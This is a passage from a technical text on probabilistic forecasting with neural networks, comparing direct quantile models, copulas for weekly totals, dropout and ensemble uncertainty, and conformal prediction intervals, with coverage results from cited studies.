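Products and warehouses with short histories are a natural test for a global model. For shipments in November 2018, Chen and colleagues separated warehouses with more than two years of data from those whose records began in 2018 and so included no previous festival. The errors are for point forecasts. The root mean squared error is relative to average volume, and the symmetric percentage error divides each miss by the average of forecast and outcome.

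| Model | Squared-error measure, long series | Squared-error measure, short series | Percentage error, long series | Percentage error, short series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 1.044 | 1.376 | 32% | 43% |
| LightGBM | 0.995 | 1.536 | 31% | 46% |
| DeepTCN-Quantile | 0.895 | 0.923 | 27% | 35% |

DeepTCN was the most accurate in both groups. Chen and colleagues write that it performed as well on the short series, which is true if accuracy is measured by squared error. DeepTCN's squared error rose by 3 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for SARIMA and 54 per cent for LightGBM. But its percentage error rose by about a third, as much as SARIMA's. Squared error gives most weight to large misses, so DeepTCN's advantage was probably greatest on the festival spike, which it could learn from other warehouses.

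### What direct forecasting gains

A direct model is fast. For a 31-day forecast, DeepTCN runs once, while DeepAR with 200 sample paths needs 6,200 network steps. A direct model also doesn't use its own predictions as inputs, so an error in one day's prediction cannot carry into later days.

The evidence that this improves accuracy is mixed. Wen and colleagues expected a variant that fed its mean forecast back week by week to do badly at long horizons. It had no particular disadvantage there, although its forecasts were usually too flat. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) compared direct forecasts from three pretrained multi-step models with forecasts made by sampling the same models one step at a time. On daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, the direct forecasts had a better CRPS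 at the later horizons. Some of the step-by-step paths broke away from a steady trend or suddenly grew exponentially. However, the models were designed for direct forecasting, so the comparison may favour it.

### The problem with weekly totals

DeepTCN treats the future days as independent once the history and covariates are given. Its probability for a whole week is the product of seven daily probabilities:

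P(y₁, …, y₇ | history) = P(y₁ | history) × … × P(y₇ | history).

Each day's distribution may be correct while their product is the wrong distribution for the week. In the shop that sells 0 units with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, the median for each day is 0 and the 0.9 quantile is 10. Adding these up over a week gives a median of 0 and a 0.9 quantile of 70. If the days are independent, the correct figures for the total are 30 and 40. But if the shop's only customer, the café, orders either every day of a week or not at all, the total is 0 with probability 0.6 and 70 with probability 0.4, so its median is 0 and its 0.9 quantile is 70. The daily distributions are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine the quantiles of the weekly total. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, prove this in general for questions that depend on several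 future steps together, such as whether a weekly total will exceed a warehouse's capacity.

Chen and colleagues recognise that adding daily quantiles does not give the quantile of the total. When a decision depends on a total, they recommend the Gaussian version, because users can draw samples from it. Sampling each day separately only helps if the days are independent. Suppose a warehouse ships 100 parcels a day on average, and each daily forecast is a correct normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Busy days tend to follow busy days, so the correlation between forecast errors is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each further day of separation. The table compares three ways to estimate the 0.9 quantile of the weekly total.

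| Method | Estimated 0.9 quantile | Weeks that stay at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| Add the seven daily 0.9 quantiles | 790 | 98.5% |
| Draw each day independently | 734 | 79% |
| Include the correlation | 753 | 90% |

A manager who relies on independent draws would expect to run out of capacity one week in ten, but would run out one week in five. If the errors tend to cancel out instead, for example because parcels delayed on Monday go out on Tuesday, independent draws make the interval too wide.

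One repair adds the missing correlation afterwards with a copula, a function that describes how quantities move together separately from their individual distributions. Baron and colleagues use a Gaussian copula:

1. Estimate the correlation ρ between neighbouring values in the recorded series, and assume a correlation of ρᵏ between steps that are k apart.
2. Draw one standard normal number for each future day, with these correlations.
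3. Convert each number to a quantile level. For example, 1.28 becomes 0.90 and 0.52 becomes 0.70.
4. Read off the forecast for each day at its level, here Monday's 0.90 quantile and Tuesday's 0.70 quantile.

The resulting paths keep the network's daily distributions. On the daily M4 data, their correlation structure scored about as well as or better than that of step-by-step sampling, and the method was 4 to 100 times as fast, depending on the forecaster. But the correlation in step 1 is between the values of the series, whereas the spread of a total depends on the correlation between forecast errors. A series with a strong, predictable trend has highly correlated values even if the errors around the trend are independent, and the copula would then make the total's interval too wide. Baron and colleagues did not report the coverage of intervals for totals.

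*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) points out that many pretrained forecasters still provide quantiles for each series and step, which do not determine a joint distribution. A builder who knows in advance which totals matter can instead train the network to output their quantiles.

### Quantiles that cross

A network that computes each quantile as a separate output can produce an impossible distribution. For example, it might estimate one day's 0.8 quantile as 112 and its 0.9 quantile as 109. True quantiles never cross, but the network's estimates can, because neighbouring quantiles are close enough for small errors to reverse their order.

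*TinyCast* (Steinhauser, 2026) examined a small convolutional network with nine quantile outputs. On one test input, at least one pair of neighbouring quantiles crossed in 21 of 48 future steps. This rose to 42 steps when the network ran in the low-precision arithmetic of a microcontroller.

The simplest remedy is to sort the outputs. In the example, 109 becomes the 0.8 quantile and 112 the 0.9 quantile, which lowers the sum of the two quantile losses by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, whatever the outcome. Sorting never makes the score worse, but it does not make badly calibrated quantiles reliable.

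Other remedies build the correct order into the network. The network can output the lowest quantile followed by positive gaps, or a spline whose slope is never negative, as in the recurrent model of Gasthaus and colleagues. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park and colleagues, 2022) addresses both crossing and totals. Its network represents a convex function, one whose slope never decreases from left to right, and the model uses that slope as the quantile function, so quantiles cannot cross. The function covers all future steps jointly, so the model can capture how they depend on each other without feeding values back into the network.

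### A distribution with heavier tails

A builder who prefers a fixed family can choose one that handles extreme values better than the normal distribution. *Parameter Efficient Deep Probabilistic Forecasting* (Sprangers, Schelter and de Rijke, 2021) does this with BiTCN, which combines two convolutional networks. One processes past values and covariates, and the other processes future covariates, so a forecast for Thursday can take account of a holiday on Friday. Their combined output gives the location and scale of a Student-t distribution, whose three degrees of freedom make its tails heavy.

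Under this Student-t distribution, a value more than four scale units from the centre has a probability of 2.8 per cent, compared with about 0.006 per cent under a normal distribution with the same scale. During training, an outcome ten scale units from the forecast adds 50 to the normal loss but only about 7 to the Student-t loss, so a single extreme day does not greatly distort the weights. With the normal output, Sprangers and colleagues had to cap the size of the training updates to keep training stable.

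Switching from the normal to the Student-t output reduced the mean quantile loss over nine levels from 0.062 to 0.052 on electricity and from 0.115 to 0.091 on road traffic. These losses include a factor of two that Chen and colleagues leave out, so they are not comparable with DeepTCN's. Removing the forward-looking network had a smaller effect, raising the loss by about 5 per cent on grocery sales, where the covariates included holidays and promotions, and by 3 per cent or less on the other three data sets.

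Sprangers and colleagues gave every neural network in their main comparison the same Student-t output, which makes it a useful test of the encoders.

| Network | Electricity | Road traffic | Grocery sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR's recurrent network | 0.057 | 0.111 | 0.422 |
| Standard TCN | 0.056 | 0.098 | 0.350 |
| BiTCN | 0.052 | 0.091 | 0.347 |
| Transformer with convolutions | 0.052 | 0.089 | 0.346 |

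With the same output distribution, the standard TCN beat the recurrent network by 2 to 17 per cent. Switching BiTCN from a normal to a Student-t output improved it by 16 and 21 per cent, so the choice of distribution mattered at least as much as the choice of encoder. BiTCN performed about as well as the Transformer, a network that weighs all past steps against each other, with an eighth to a third as many parameters. Sprangers and colleagues did not report coverage either.

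### Coverage of a single quantile

Banks and investors often need only one extreme quantile, such as value at risk, which is the loss that a holding should exceed with no more than a given small probability, such as 5 per cent on any day. Petneházi (2019), in *Quantile Convolutional Neural Networks for Value at Risk Forecasting*, trained a six-layer dilated network with the quantile loss to forecast value at risk one day ahead. He used ten years of daily returns for 100 American stocks and kept the last three years for testing. He trained one network per stock and a joint network on all of them, then counted how often losses exceeded the forecast.

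| Model | Target 5% | Target 1% | Target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantile of past returns | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| GARCH, a classical volatility model | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Network trained on one stock | 12.7% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on all stocks | 4.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The single-stock networks had the right kind of output and the right loss function, but the stocks' losses exceeded the networks' 0.1 per cent forecasts 25 times as often as they should have. Extreme days are rare, and one stock's history contains too few of them for a network to learn from. The joint network came close to the 5 and 1 per cent targets.

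A fixed quantile did about as well on this count, but it does not adjust to current conditions. At the 5 per cent level, the joint network's average value at risk was 20 per cent lower, so an investor could hold less money in reserve. Its misses were also harder to predict. Petneházi tested whether recent misses and the forecast itself helped to predict the next miss. If the forecasts are right, they should not. The test rejected the joint network for 5 stocks out of 100, GARCH for 21 and the fixed quantile for 53.

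### TinyCast: 146,505 parameters and nine quantiles

TinyCast, released in August 2026, is a pretrained forecaster with far fewer parameters than most. Its premise is that a network this small should not use parameters to learn seasonal cycles that a simple calculation can find. A Fourier transform, which splits a series into regular cycles, identifies up to four significant periods, such as 24 and 168 hours. An encoder with ten layers of dilated convolutions then processes the last 2,048 values. To forecast a future hour, the decoder averages the encoder's outputs from past hours at the same point in each cycle. It combines these averages with a summary of the history and a correction for nearby steps, and outputs nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9.

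Steinhauser tested it on GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks without training on them. The scores are relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle and scores 1. The table also includes *Fracast-0* (2026), an even smaller model from the following month, and two larger pretrained forecasters. PatchTST and DeepAR were trained on the series they forecast.

| Model | Parameters | Point error | Weighted quantile loss |
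|---|---|---|---|
| Fracast-0 | 85,000 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
| TinyCast | 146,505 | 0.774 | 0.545 |
| TTM-R3 | 1.4 million | 0.724 | 0.520 |
| FlowState | 9.1 million | 0.726 | 0.502 |
| PatchTST | – | 0.849 | 0.587 |
| DeepAR | – | 1.343 | 0.853 |

TinyCast's quantile loss is only 9 per cent higher than that of FlowState, which has 62 times as many parameters. TinyCast can run on a microcontroller, where 48 steps take about four seconds, but its quantile loss rises to 0.581 there.

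Over all tasks, however, TinyCast's 80 per cent intervals contained only 68 per cent of outcomes. Coverage fell from 83 per cent on short-term tasks to 67 on medium-term ones and 60 on long-term ones, probably because TinyCast forecasts directly only within blocks of 48 steps. For longer forecasts, it adds each block's median forecast to the history and continues as if those values had occurred. As in the DeepAR example, feeding back a single value makes the later intervals too narrow.

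Steinhauser tried feeding back a randomly chosen quantile instead of the median. Long-term coverage rose from 60 to 66 per cent, which closes less than a third of the gap to 80 per cent. The remaining error could come from the block-by-block procedure or from quantiles that are already too narrow. Averaging over many sampled paths would help distinguish these causes, but it would require more computation than such a small device can handle.

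## What can be added to a network that gives only point forecasts?

Many organisations already have a trained network that returns one number per step and would rather not give it a new output layer and loss like those of DeepAR or DeepTCN. They can measure parameter uncertainty by estimating how much the network's forecasts would change if training had ended with different weights. Or they can leave the network unchanged and set the width of an interval from its errors on data held back from training. Conformal prediction does this with a mathematical guarantee on coverage, but only under an assumption that time series usually violate.

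### A distribution over the weights

A Bayesian neural network treats its weights W the way Bayesian structural time series treats its variances. The prior is often a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each weight, and the forecast averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | data) dW.

But a network has thousands of weights or more, where a structural model has only a few variances, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over that many weights. Zhu and Laptev note that most approximations need a different loss and training procedure, and sometimes twice as many parameters. Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021), in *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, add that the results depend on a good prior, which is hard to choose in practice.

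Forecasters therefore usually replace the integral with an average over several versions of the network. If each version gives a mean and a variance, they combine as follows:

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means.

Suppose three networks forecast tomorrow's sales with means of 8, 10 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 2. The average variance is 4 and the variance of the means is 2.67, so the total variance is 6.67. With a normal approximation, the 90 per cent interval extends 4.25 units on each side of 10, compared with 3.29 for a single network.

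The 4 is observation noise and the 2.67 is parameter uncertainty. Networks that give only point forecasts supply only the 2.67. An interval based on that alone would cover about 70 per cent of outcomes instead of 90, and training 300 networks instead of three would not fix it. If all the networks agreed, the interval would have zero width, however noisy the sales. The forecaster therefore has to estimate the observation noise separately.

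### Uber's forecaster with dropout

Dropout randomly blanks out network units during training, as in the TCN. Forecasters normally switch it off afterwards. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani showed that leaving it on and running the network repeatedly approximates Bayesian inference. The average of the runs serves as the point forecast, and their variance measures parameter uncertainty (*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, 2026).

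Zhu and Laptev used this method at Uber to forecast the number of completed trips per day.

1. They trained a two-layer LSTM encoder to summarise 28 days of trips, using a decoder that had to construct the following days from the summary.
2. They discarded the decoder and trained a second network, with three ordinary layers, to forecast the next day from the summary and from facts such as holidays.
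3. To make a forecast, they ran both networks a few hundred times, each time blanking out 5 per cent of the units in every layer, and computed the variance of the results.
4. They estimated the noise variance as the average squared error on four months of held-back data, and added it to the variance from step 3.

The data covered four years in eight North American cities, with the last eight months for testing. The table shows how often the 95 per cent intervals contained the actual number of trips.

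| Sources of uncertainty included | Average | Lowest city | Highest city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in the second network only | 78.2% | 71.9% | 85.9% |
| Dropout in both networks | 90.6% | 80.2% | 95.8% |
| Dropout in both networks, plus noise | 95.2% | 90.5% | 99.2% |

The average in the last row is almost exactly right, but Chicago had nearly twice as many misses as intended and Boston had almost none.

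Zhu and Laptev believe the improvement from 78 to 91 per cent came from dropout in the encoder capturing model misspecification. But dropout in more layers adds randomness whether or not the model is misspecified, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. They also did not report coverage with the noise term alone, so it is unclear how much dropout contributed to the final figure. Their noise estimate comes from errors on held-out data, which already include the effect of imperfect weights. They acknowledge that this makes the estimate too high. Adding the dropout term to it therefore counts part of the parameter uncertainty twice.

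With dropout, the width of the intervals varied from day to day, unlike a fixed error margin. The intervals were widest on New Year's Eve, usually the hardest day to predict. In a separate test on 100 system metrics, the intervals flagged all 17 real anomalies and raised four false alarms.

### Why the dropout rate matters

The spread from dropout depends on a number that the developer chooses. Suppose a forecast of 10 is the sum of 100 hidden units that contribute 0.1 each. Dropout blanks out each unit with probability p and divides the remaining contributions by 1 − p, so that the average stays at 10. The variance of the forecast is then

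100 × 0.1² × p / (1 − p) = p / (1 − p).

The standard deviation is 0.23 for a dropout rate of 5 per cent, 0.65 for 30 per cent and 1 for 50 per cent. The formula does not include the amount of training data, although parameter uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. Data can affect the spread only through the trained weights. Retraining at each rate would also change the weights, which may offset some of the difference in spread between rates.

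Zhu and Laptev found the estimated uncertainty "relatively stable across a range of p", but they gave no figures. They chose the dropout rate that performed best on the held-back data. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) instead fixed the rate at 30 per cent without such a check, and the coverage of the dropout intervals was far from the 90 per cent target. Dropout is therefore an easy way to find out which forecasts are less certain than others, but the overall width of the intervals still needs checking against real errors.

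### Ensembles and networks with random weights

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025), a medical imaging paper, cites an argument by Fort and colleagues that ensembles generally do better than dropout because their members are less correlated. However, five networks need five times as much computation for training and forecasting. And because the members are trained on the same records, their forecasts may be close together but wrong for an event missing from those records, such as a shopping festival.

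An echo state network makes large ensembles affordable because most of its weights need no training. It is a recurrent network whose input and recurrent weights are random and stay fixed. Klein, Smith and Nott (2023), in *Deep distributional time series models*, used networks of the form

hₜ = tanh(V·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ)

yₜ = β₀ + β₁·hₜ + β₂·hₜ² + εₜ,

where V and U are the random weights, x contains past prices and hₜ² is the square of each hidden number. About nine in ten entries of V and U are zero. With 120 hidden numbers, only the 241 coefficients β and the noise remain to be estimated. This is a linear regression, so standard Bayesian sampling works. Klein and colleagues drew 100 sets of random weights, fitted the output layer for each and averaged the 100 forecast distributions.

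To save time, Klein and colleagues made forecasts using the posterior mean of the output weights, β, instead of the full posterior, after finding that this could be almost as accurate. The forecasts therefore ignore uncertainty about the output weights and reflect parameter uncertainty only through differences between the 100 networks.

Four versions of the model forecast half-hourly electricity prices in five Australian regions in 2019, up to 24 hours ahead. Three differ only in the distribution of the noise ε. The fourth uses a copula, which preserves the observed overall distribution of prices while letting past prices change the whole shape of each forecast. The benchmark, GAMLSS, is a statistical regression in which past prices determine the parameters of the distribution. The table shows the coverage of 95 per cent intervals for the benchmark and three of the four versions.

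| Model | Half an hour ahead | 6 hours ahead | 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMLSS | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Echo state, normal noise | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| Echo state, skewed Student-t noise | 86% | 82% | 77% |
| Echo state, copula | 93% | 86% | 87% |

All the echo state versions average over 100 networks, but their coverage a day ahead ranges from 61 to 87 per cent because they use different output distributions. Even the best version missed more than twice as many outcomes as intended, so averaging over random weights did not compensate for the model's remaining errors. Electricity prices are an especially hard test because they sometimes spike to many times their usual level.

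### Intervals from held-out errors

Conformal prediction takes the network as finished and does not ask where its errors come from. The simplest version is the split method:

1. Hold back n cases from training.
2. Forecast each of them and record the absolute error.
3. Sort the errors and find the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable share of misses.
4. Report every new forecast plus or minus that error.

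With 99 held-out errors and a 90 per cent target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 7 units, a forecast of 40 becomes an interval from 33 to 47.

If the new error is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, so the interval is guaranteed to cover the outcome with probability 90 per cent. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the network forecasts poorly, though a poor network gets wide intervals.

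For a 90 per cent interval with nine held-out errors, k is 9, so the method uses the largest error. With fewer than nine, k is greater than the number of errors, so no finite interval has the guarantee. A 99 per cent interval needs at least 99 held-out errors.

The 90 per cent is also an average over all the sets of held-out errors that the forecaster might have drawn. With 99 errors, the intervals' true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across those sets.

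Held-out errors avoid the overfitting bias of training errors, but they use up data. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) required held-out periods at least twice as long as the forecast horizon. This excluded series with short histories and reduced the M5 retail data from 30,490 series to 28,298.

The basic method also gives every forecast interval the same width. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a version for models that already output a lower and an upper quantile. Each outcome's score is its distance from the nearest quantile, with a negative sign if the outcome falls between the two. If a network forecasts 10 to 20, an outcome of 23 scores 3 and an outcome of 15 scores −5. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 2, the forecaster extends every interval by 2 on each side, so volatile evenings keep wider intervals than quiet nights.

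### Why time series break the assumption

The counting argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of time series that are not. Hot days tend to follow hot days, so held-out errors from a mild period understate the error of a forecast made just after a heat spike. Volatile days in the stock market also cluster. And if a viral video permanently triples a website's traffic on 1 December, errors from January to November give almost no information about the new level.

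Stocker and colleagues prove that the split method loses only a little coverage if a series keeps the same distribution and its dependence on past values fades quickly. A lasting change in the distribution is much more damaging, and their theory guarantees little about coverage in that case.

### Treating each series as one case

Stankevičiūtė and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring whole series, rather than time steps, to be exchangeable. This suits a data set of many similar, independent series, such as the records of different patients, because the order of the patients doesn't matter even though the order of the days does. Their conformal forecasting recurrent network is an LSTM that forecasts all H future steps directly. They run it on held-out series and collect a separate list of errors for each step.

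They also aim for a stronger result, that the whole future path stays inside the intervals with probability at least 90 per cent, so they use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable share of misses by the number of steps. With five steps, each interval may miss 2 per cent of the time, so the chance of at least one miss is at most 5 × 2 = 10 per cent, whatever the correlation between steps.

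The conformal method was compared with an LSTM that used dropout and one that output quantiles. The table shows how often the whole path stayed inside each method's intervals, and it also includes the conformal method without the Bonferroni correction.

| Data | Steps ahead | Dropout | Quantile network | Conformal, uncorrected | Conformal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts | 2 | 40.2% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
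| Brain signals (EEG) | 10 | 3.3% | 48.0% | 59.4% | 96.5% |
| Covid-19 cases by UK district | 50 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 55.5% | 89.7% |

Only the corrected method came close to or exceeded 90 per cent on all three data sets. But much of its lead comes from the correction, which the quantile network did not have. If ten steps were independent and each interval covered 90 per cent of outcomes, the whole path would stay inside the intervals only 35 per cent of the time. The quantile network's 48 per cent on brain signals therefore doesn't show that its individual intervals were bad. On blood counts, the quantile network did as well as the uncorrected conformal method.

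Dropout appears to have failed in an experiment with simulated series, where its intervals contained the path less than 6 per cent of the time. When the researchers raised the noise, the conformal intervals widened from 20 to 49, while the dropout intervals widened only from 3.0 to 4.2. This suggests that the dropout intervals mostly left out observation noise, which Zhu and Laptev had added separately.

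The corrected intervals were about three times as wide as the quantile network's on brain signals and more than five times as wide on Covid-19 cases. The guarantee did not apply to the Covid-19 intervals. With 50 forecast steps, each interval may miss only 0.2 per cent of the time, which requires at least 499 held-out series. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues had 100, so under their own formula no finite interval would have been valid.

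With the Covid-19 data, a forecaster can measure errors over the next 50 days in other districts only after those days have passed in the target district too. A live forecast therefore has to use errors from an earlier period. Even if the districts are exchangeable with one another, an earlier wave of infections may not be exchangeable with the next one.

### Ensembles that supply their own held-out errors

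Many forecasters have only one series and can't spare half of it for calibration. Xu and Xie (2020) propose EnbPI for this case in *Conformal prediction for time series*. It trains a set of models, which can be neural networks, on random resamples of the history. Each resample leaves out about 37 per cent of the time steps, so with 25 networks, about nine were not trained on a given step. The difference between the average forecast of those nine and the observed value is an out-of-sample error, which can be computed for every step in the history.

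The ends of the interval are the point forecast plus two quantiles of these errors. The quantiles don't have to be symmetrical. A 90 per cent interval could use the 2nd and 92nd percentiles if they are closer together than the 5th and 95th. As new outcomes arrive, their errors replace the oldest ones, and the network doesn't need retraining.

The guarantee is only approximate. Coverage approaches 90 per cent as the history grows if the networks converge on the true relationship between inputs and outcomes, and if the errors are either independent with a stable distribution or have dependence that fades fast enough. One term in the proof, √(log(16T)/T) for T observations, is still about 0.10 when T is 1,000, so the theory allows coverage to differ substantially from 90 per cent at realistic sample sizes. Xu and Xie also warn that this difference may never disappear if the model overfits.

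The basic method uses one pool of errors for all situations, so its intervals do not widen when the inputs indicate a volatile day. Xu and Xie's later refinement, sequential predictive conformal inference, predicts the quantiles of the next error from recent errors.

### Correcting the interval after every miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, assumes nothing about the data. It changes the requested miss rate after each outcome:

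αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where α is the target, γ is a step size and missₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the requested rate from 0.1 to 0.0955, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it to 0.1005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the rate is stable only when one outcome in ten falls outside. After 23 misses in a row, the requested rate drops below zero and the next interval is infinitely wide.

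Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting rate. In the example, this is 181/T. After 1,000 steps the limit is 18 percentage points, so the guarantee allows anything from no misses to 28 per cent. After 10,000 steps it is 1.8 points.

The test used the daily volatility of share prices. A GARCH model, refitted on the latest 1,250 trading days, made the point forecasts. With a fixed miss rate, two-year average coverage moved far from 90 per cent for four of 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage stayed within the range expected from chance.

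Intervals can be bad even when their long-run average coverage is right. A forecaster who gives an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time has exactly 90 per cent coverage. The adaptive rule can also alternate between intervals that are too wide and too narrow if the step size is large. If the step size is too small, the rule adjusts slowly and behaves much like the fixed version.

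Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that part of this trade-off is unavoidable. Even with perfect 90 per cent intervals, the number of misses over a million independent forecasts varies around 100,000 with a standard deviation of 300. In the example above, the adaptive rule keeps the total within 181 of the target however long it runs, so it must sometimes make an interval too wide or too narrow to correct the count. They prove that a method can guarantee average coverage on any data and still match the split method's rate of error on independent data, but only if the permitted deviation shrinks no faster than 1/√T. Any tighter guarantee makes coverage at individual moments worse.

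### How the methods compare

Stocker and colleagues tested these methods on simulated series, using a simple autoregression that they never refitted. In one test, the mean of the series jumped by one standard deviation of the noise at the start of the test period. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, used more than 3,000 monthly sales series and ARIMA forecasts up to 12 months ahead. The target coverage was 90 per cent in both studies.

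| Method | Guarantee | Stable simulated series | After the jump | Monthly sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 90% on average, if cases are exchangeable | about 90% | 84% | reached 90%, with separate errors per horizon |
| Whole series as cases | whole path inside with 90% probability, if series are exchangeable | – | – | reached 90% for whole paths |
| EnbPI | close to 90% with a long history and stable errors | about 90% | about 90% | fell short |
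| Adaptive | long-run average of 90% on any data | about 90% | about 90% | reached 90% |

The split method's coverage was good enough until the distribution jumped, as the theory predicts. Stocker and colleagues also report good coverage after the jump for two versions that give more weight to recent errors. This is puzzling because, by their description, all those errors came from before the jump.

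The studies' results for EnbPI differ. It had the widest intervals in the simulations but fell short on real sales, where sequential predictive conformal inference did even worse. Sabashvili suggests that these methods' assumptions about errors do not suit ARIMA forecasts. The much longer horizon could also contribute.

In Sabashvili's test, the split method with separate errors for each horizon scored best on a measure that combines interval width and misses. ARIMA's own intervals, which assume normal errors, came second and also reached 90 per cent coverage. Conformal prediction therefore added only a little to a model that already had a forecast distribution. A network that gives only point forecasts has more to gain, but neither study used one.

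### Right on average, wrong on Saturdays

Conformal intervals can cover some periods better than others, just as the fixed error margin covered night hours better than evening ones. If a shop's intervals contain every outcome from Sunday to Friday but only 30 per cent of Saturday outcomes, overall coverage is still 90 per cent.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* tested a network retrained to output intervals for solar power. The intervals covered 88.5 per cent of outcomes overall but only 72 per cent at the worst time step. Average coverage can also hide poor coverage after the data's distribution changes. In simulations for *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), adaptive conformal inference with three standard forecasters covered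 91 to 96 per cent of outcomes overall in one setting, but these methods did not reliably keep coverage near 90 per cent after the change.

Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee correct coverage for every input, but a forecaster can improve coverage in the situations that matter most, for example by calibrating Saturdays separately. A 90 per cent interval then needs at least nine held-out Saturdays, and collecting 99 errors takes almost two years. For a weekly total, the forecaster can apply the split method to errors in the total, which avoids modelling how the days are related.

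Another way is to divide each error by the spread that the model predicts for that day. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.8, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.8 predicted standard deviations, so it is wide on Saturdays if the model expects Saturdays to be volatile. Gibbs and Candès scaled their errors in a similar way in the share price test. But this requires a model that predicts the spread as well as the mean, and a network that outputs a single number doesn't predict the spread.

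## How much data does a network trained from scratch need?

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the forecaster's own series. The amount of data it needs depends on how much structure the model assumes, how many series share its weights and how predictable those series are.

### Two variances or 33,280 weights

The local-level model has two unknown parameters, the variance of the level's drift and the variance of the observation noise. The model's form fixes everything else, so the data only have to determine how fast the weights on past values shrink. It cannot represent a yearly cycle, but it is unlikely to produce very poor forecasts when fitted to a few years of monthly data.

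A recurrent network assumes much less. For car parts, Salinas and colleagues used three layers of 40 LSTM cells. Suppose the network has five inputs each month. Every cell computes four weighted sums, one for each of its three gates and one for the proposed new value. In the first layer, each sum has 46 weights, for the 5 inputs, the 40 hidden numbers from the previous month and a constant. In the other two layers it has 81, because the 40 cells below take the place of the five inputs. The total is

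4 × 40 × 46 + 2 × (4 × 40 × 81) = 33,280 weights.

Each car part has only 42 months of training data, so a network trained on one part would have almost 800 weights for every recorded value.

Flexibility can harm forecasts long before a model reaches that size. A linear regression that predicts each month's sales from the previous 12 months would have 30 usable cases in the 42 months of data to estimate 12 coefficients. By the regression formulas given earlier, its squared error would be about 40 per cent above the noise variance on new months but 40 per cent below it on the training months. A nominal 90 per cent interval based on the training errors would therefore cover only about 72 per cent of new outcomes.

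Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the total squared error by 18 (30 cases minus 12 coefficients) instead of 30, which raises coverage to about 84 per cent. Neural networks have no equally simple correction. Dropout and early stopping restrain the weights, so nobody can say how many of the 33,280 act as free parameters.

### Learning from one series at a time

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, tested how the two approaches compare as a series gets longer. An earlier study had found that statistical methods beat machine learning on 1,045 monthly series, but none of those series had more than 144 observations.

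Cerqueira and colleagues took 90 series from various fields and cut each to 1,000 observations. They trained ten methods on the first 18 values, forecast the next value, added that value to the training data and repeated this to the end of the series. Five of the methods were statistical, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and five were machine learning methods, such as random forests, which average many decision trees. At each step they ranked the ten methods by error and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

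The statistical methods performed better with up to 144 observations, which confirms the earlier result. With longer histories, the machine learning methods did better on forecasts one step ahead. On forecasts 18 steps ahead they only equalled the statistical methods, and that was after the researchers left out the weak seasonal naive method. The differences were small. Averaged over all training sizes, the best one-step method was a rule-based regression with a mean rank of 5.11, compared with 5.26 for ARIMA and a middle rank of 5.5. ARIMA was the best method at 18 steps.

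None of the ten methods was a neural network, so the study gives no threshold for an LSTM or a TCN. It does show that methods with weaker assumptions can need hundreds of observations from a single series before they outperform methods with stronger ones. An hourly series reaches 1,000 observations in six weeks, but a monthly one takes 83 years.

### One network for all the series

A global model has more cases to learn from because it fits one set of weights to all the series. If all 1,046 car parts followed the same 12-coefficient equation, one regression could use 31,380 cases, and the extra error would fall from 40 per cent of the noise to 0.04 per cent.

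Salinas and colleagues give these training sizes for DeepAR:

| Data | Series | Training windows | Cells per layer | Time for training and forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts, monthly | 1,046 | 35,000 | 40 | 5 minutes |
| Electricity, hourly | 370 | 500,000 | 40 | 7 hours |
| Road traffic, hourly | 963 | 500,000 | 40 | 3 hours |
| Amazon products, subset, weekly | 39,700 | 2 million | 120 | 3 hours |
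| Amazon products, full set, weekly | 534,884 | 2 million | 120 | 10 hours |

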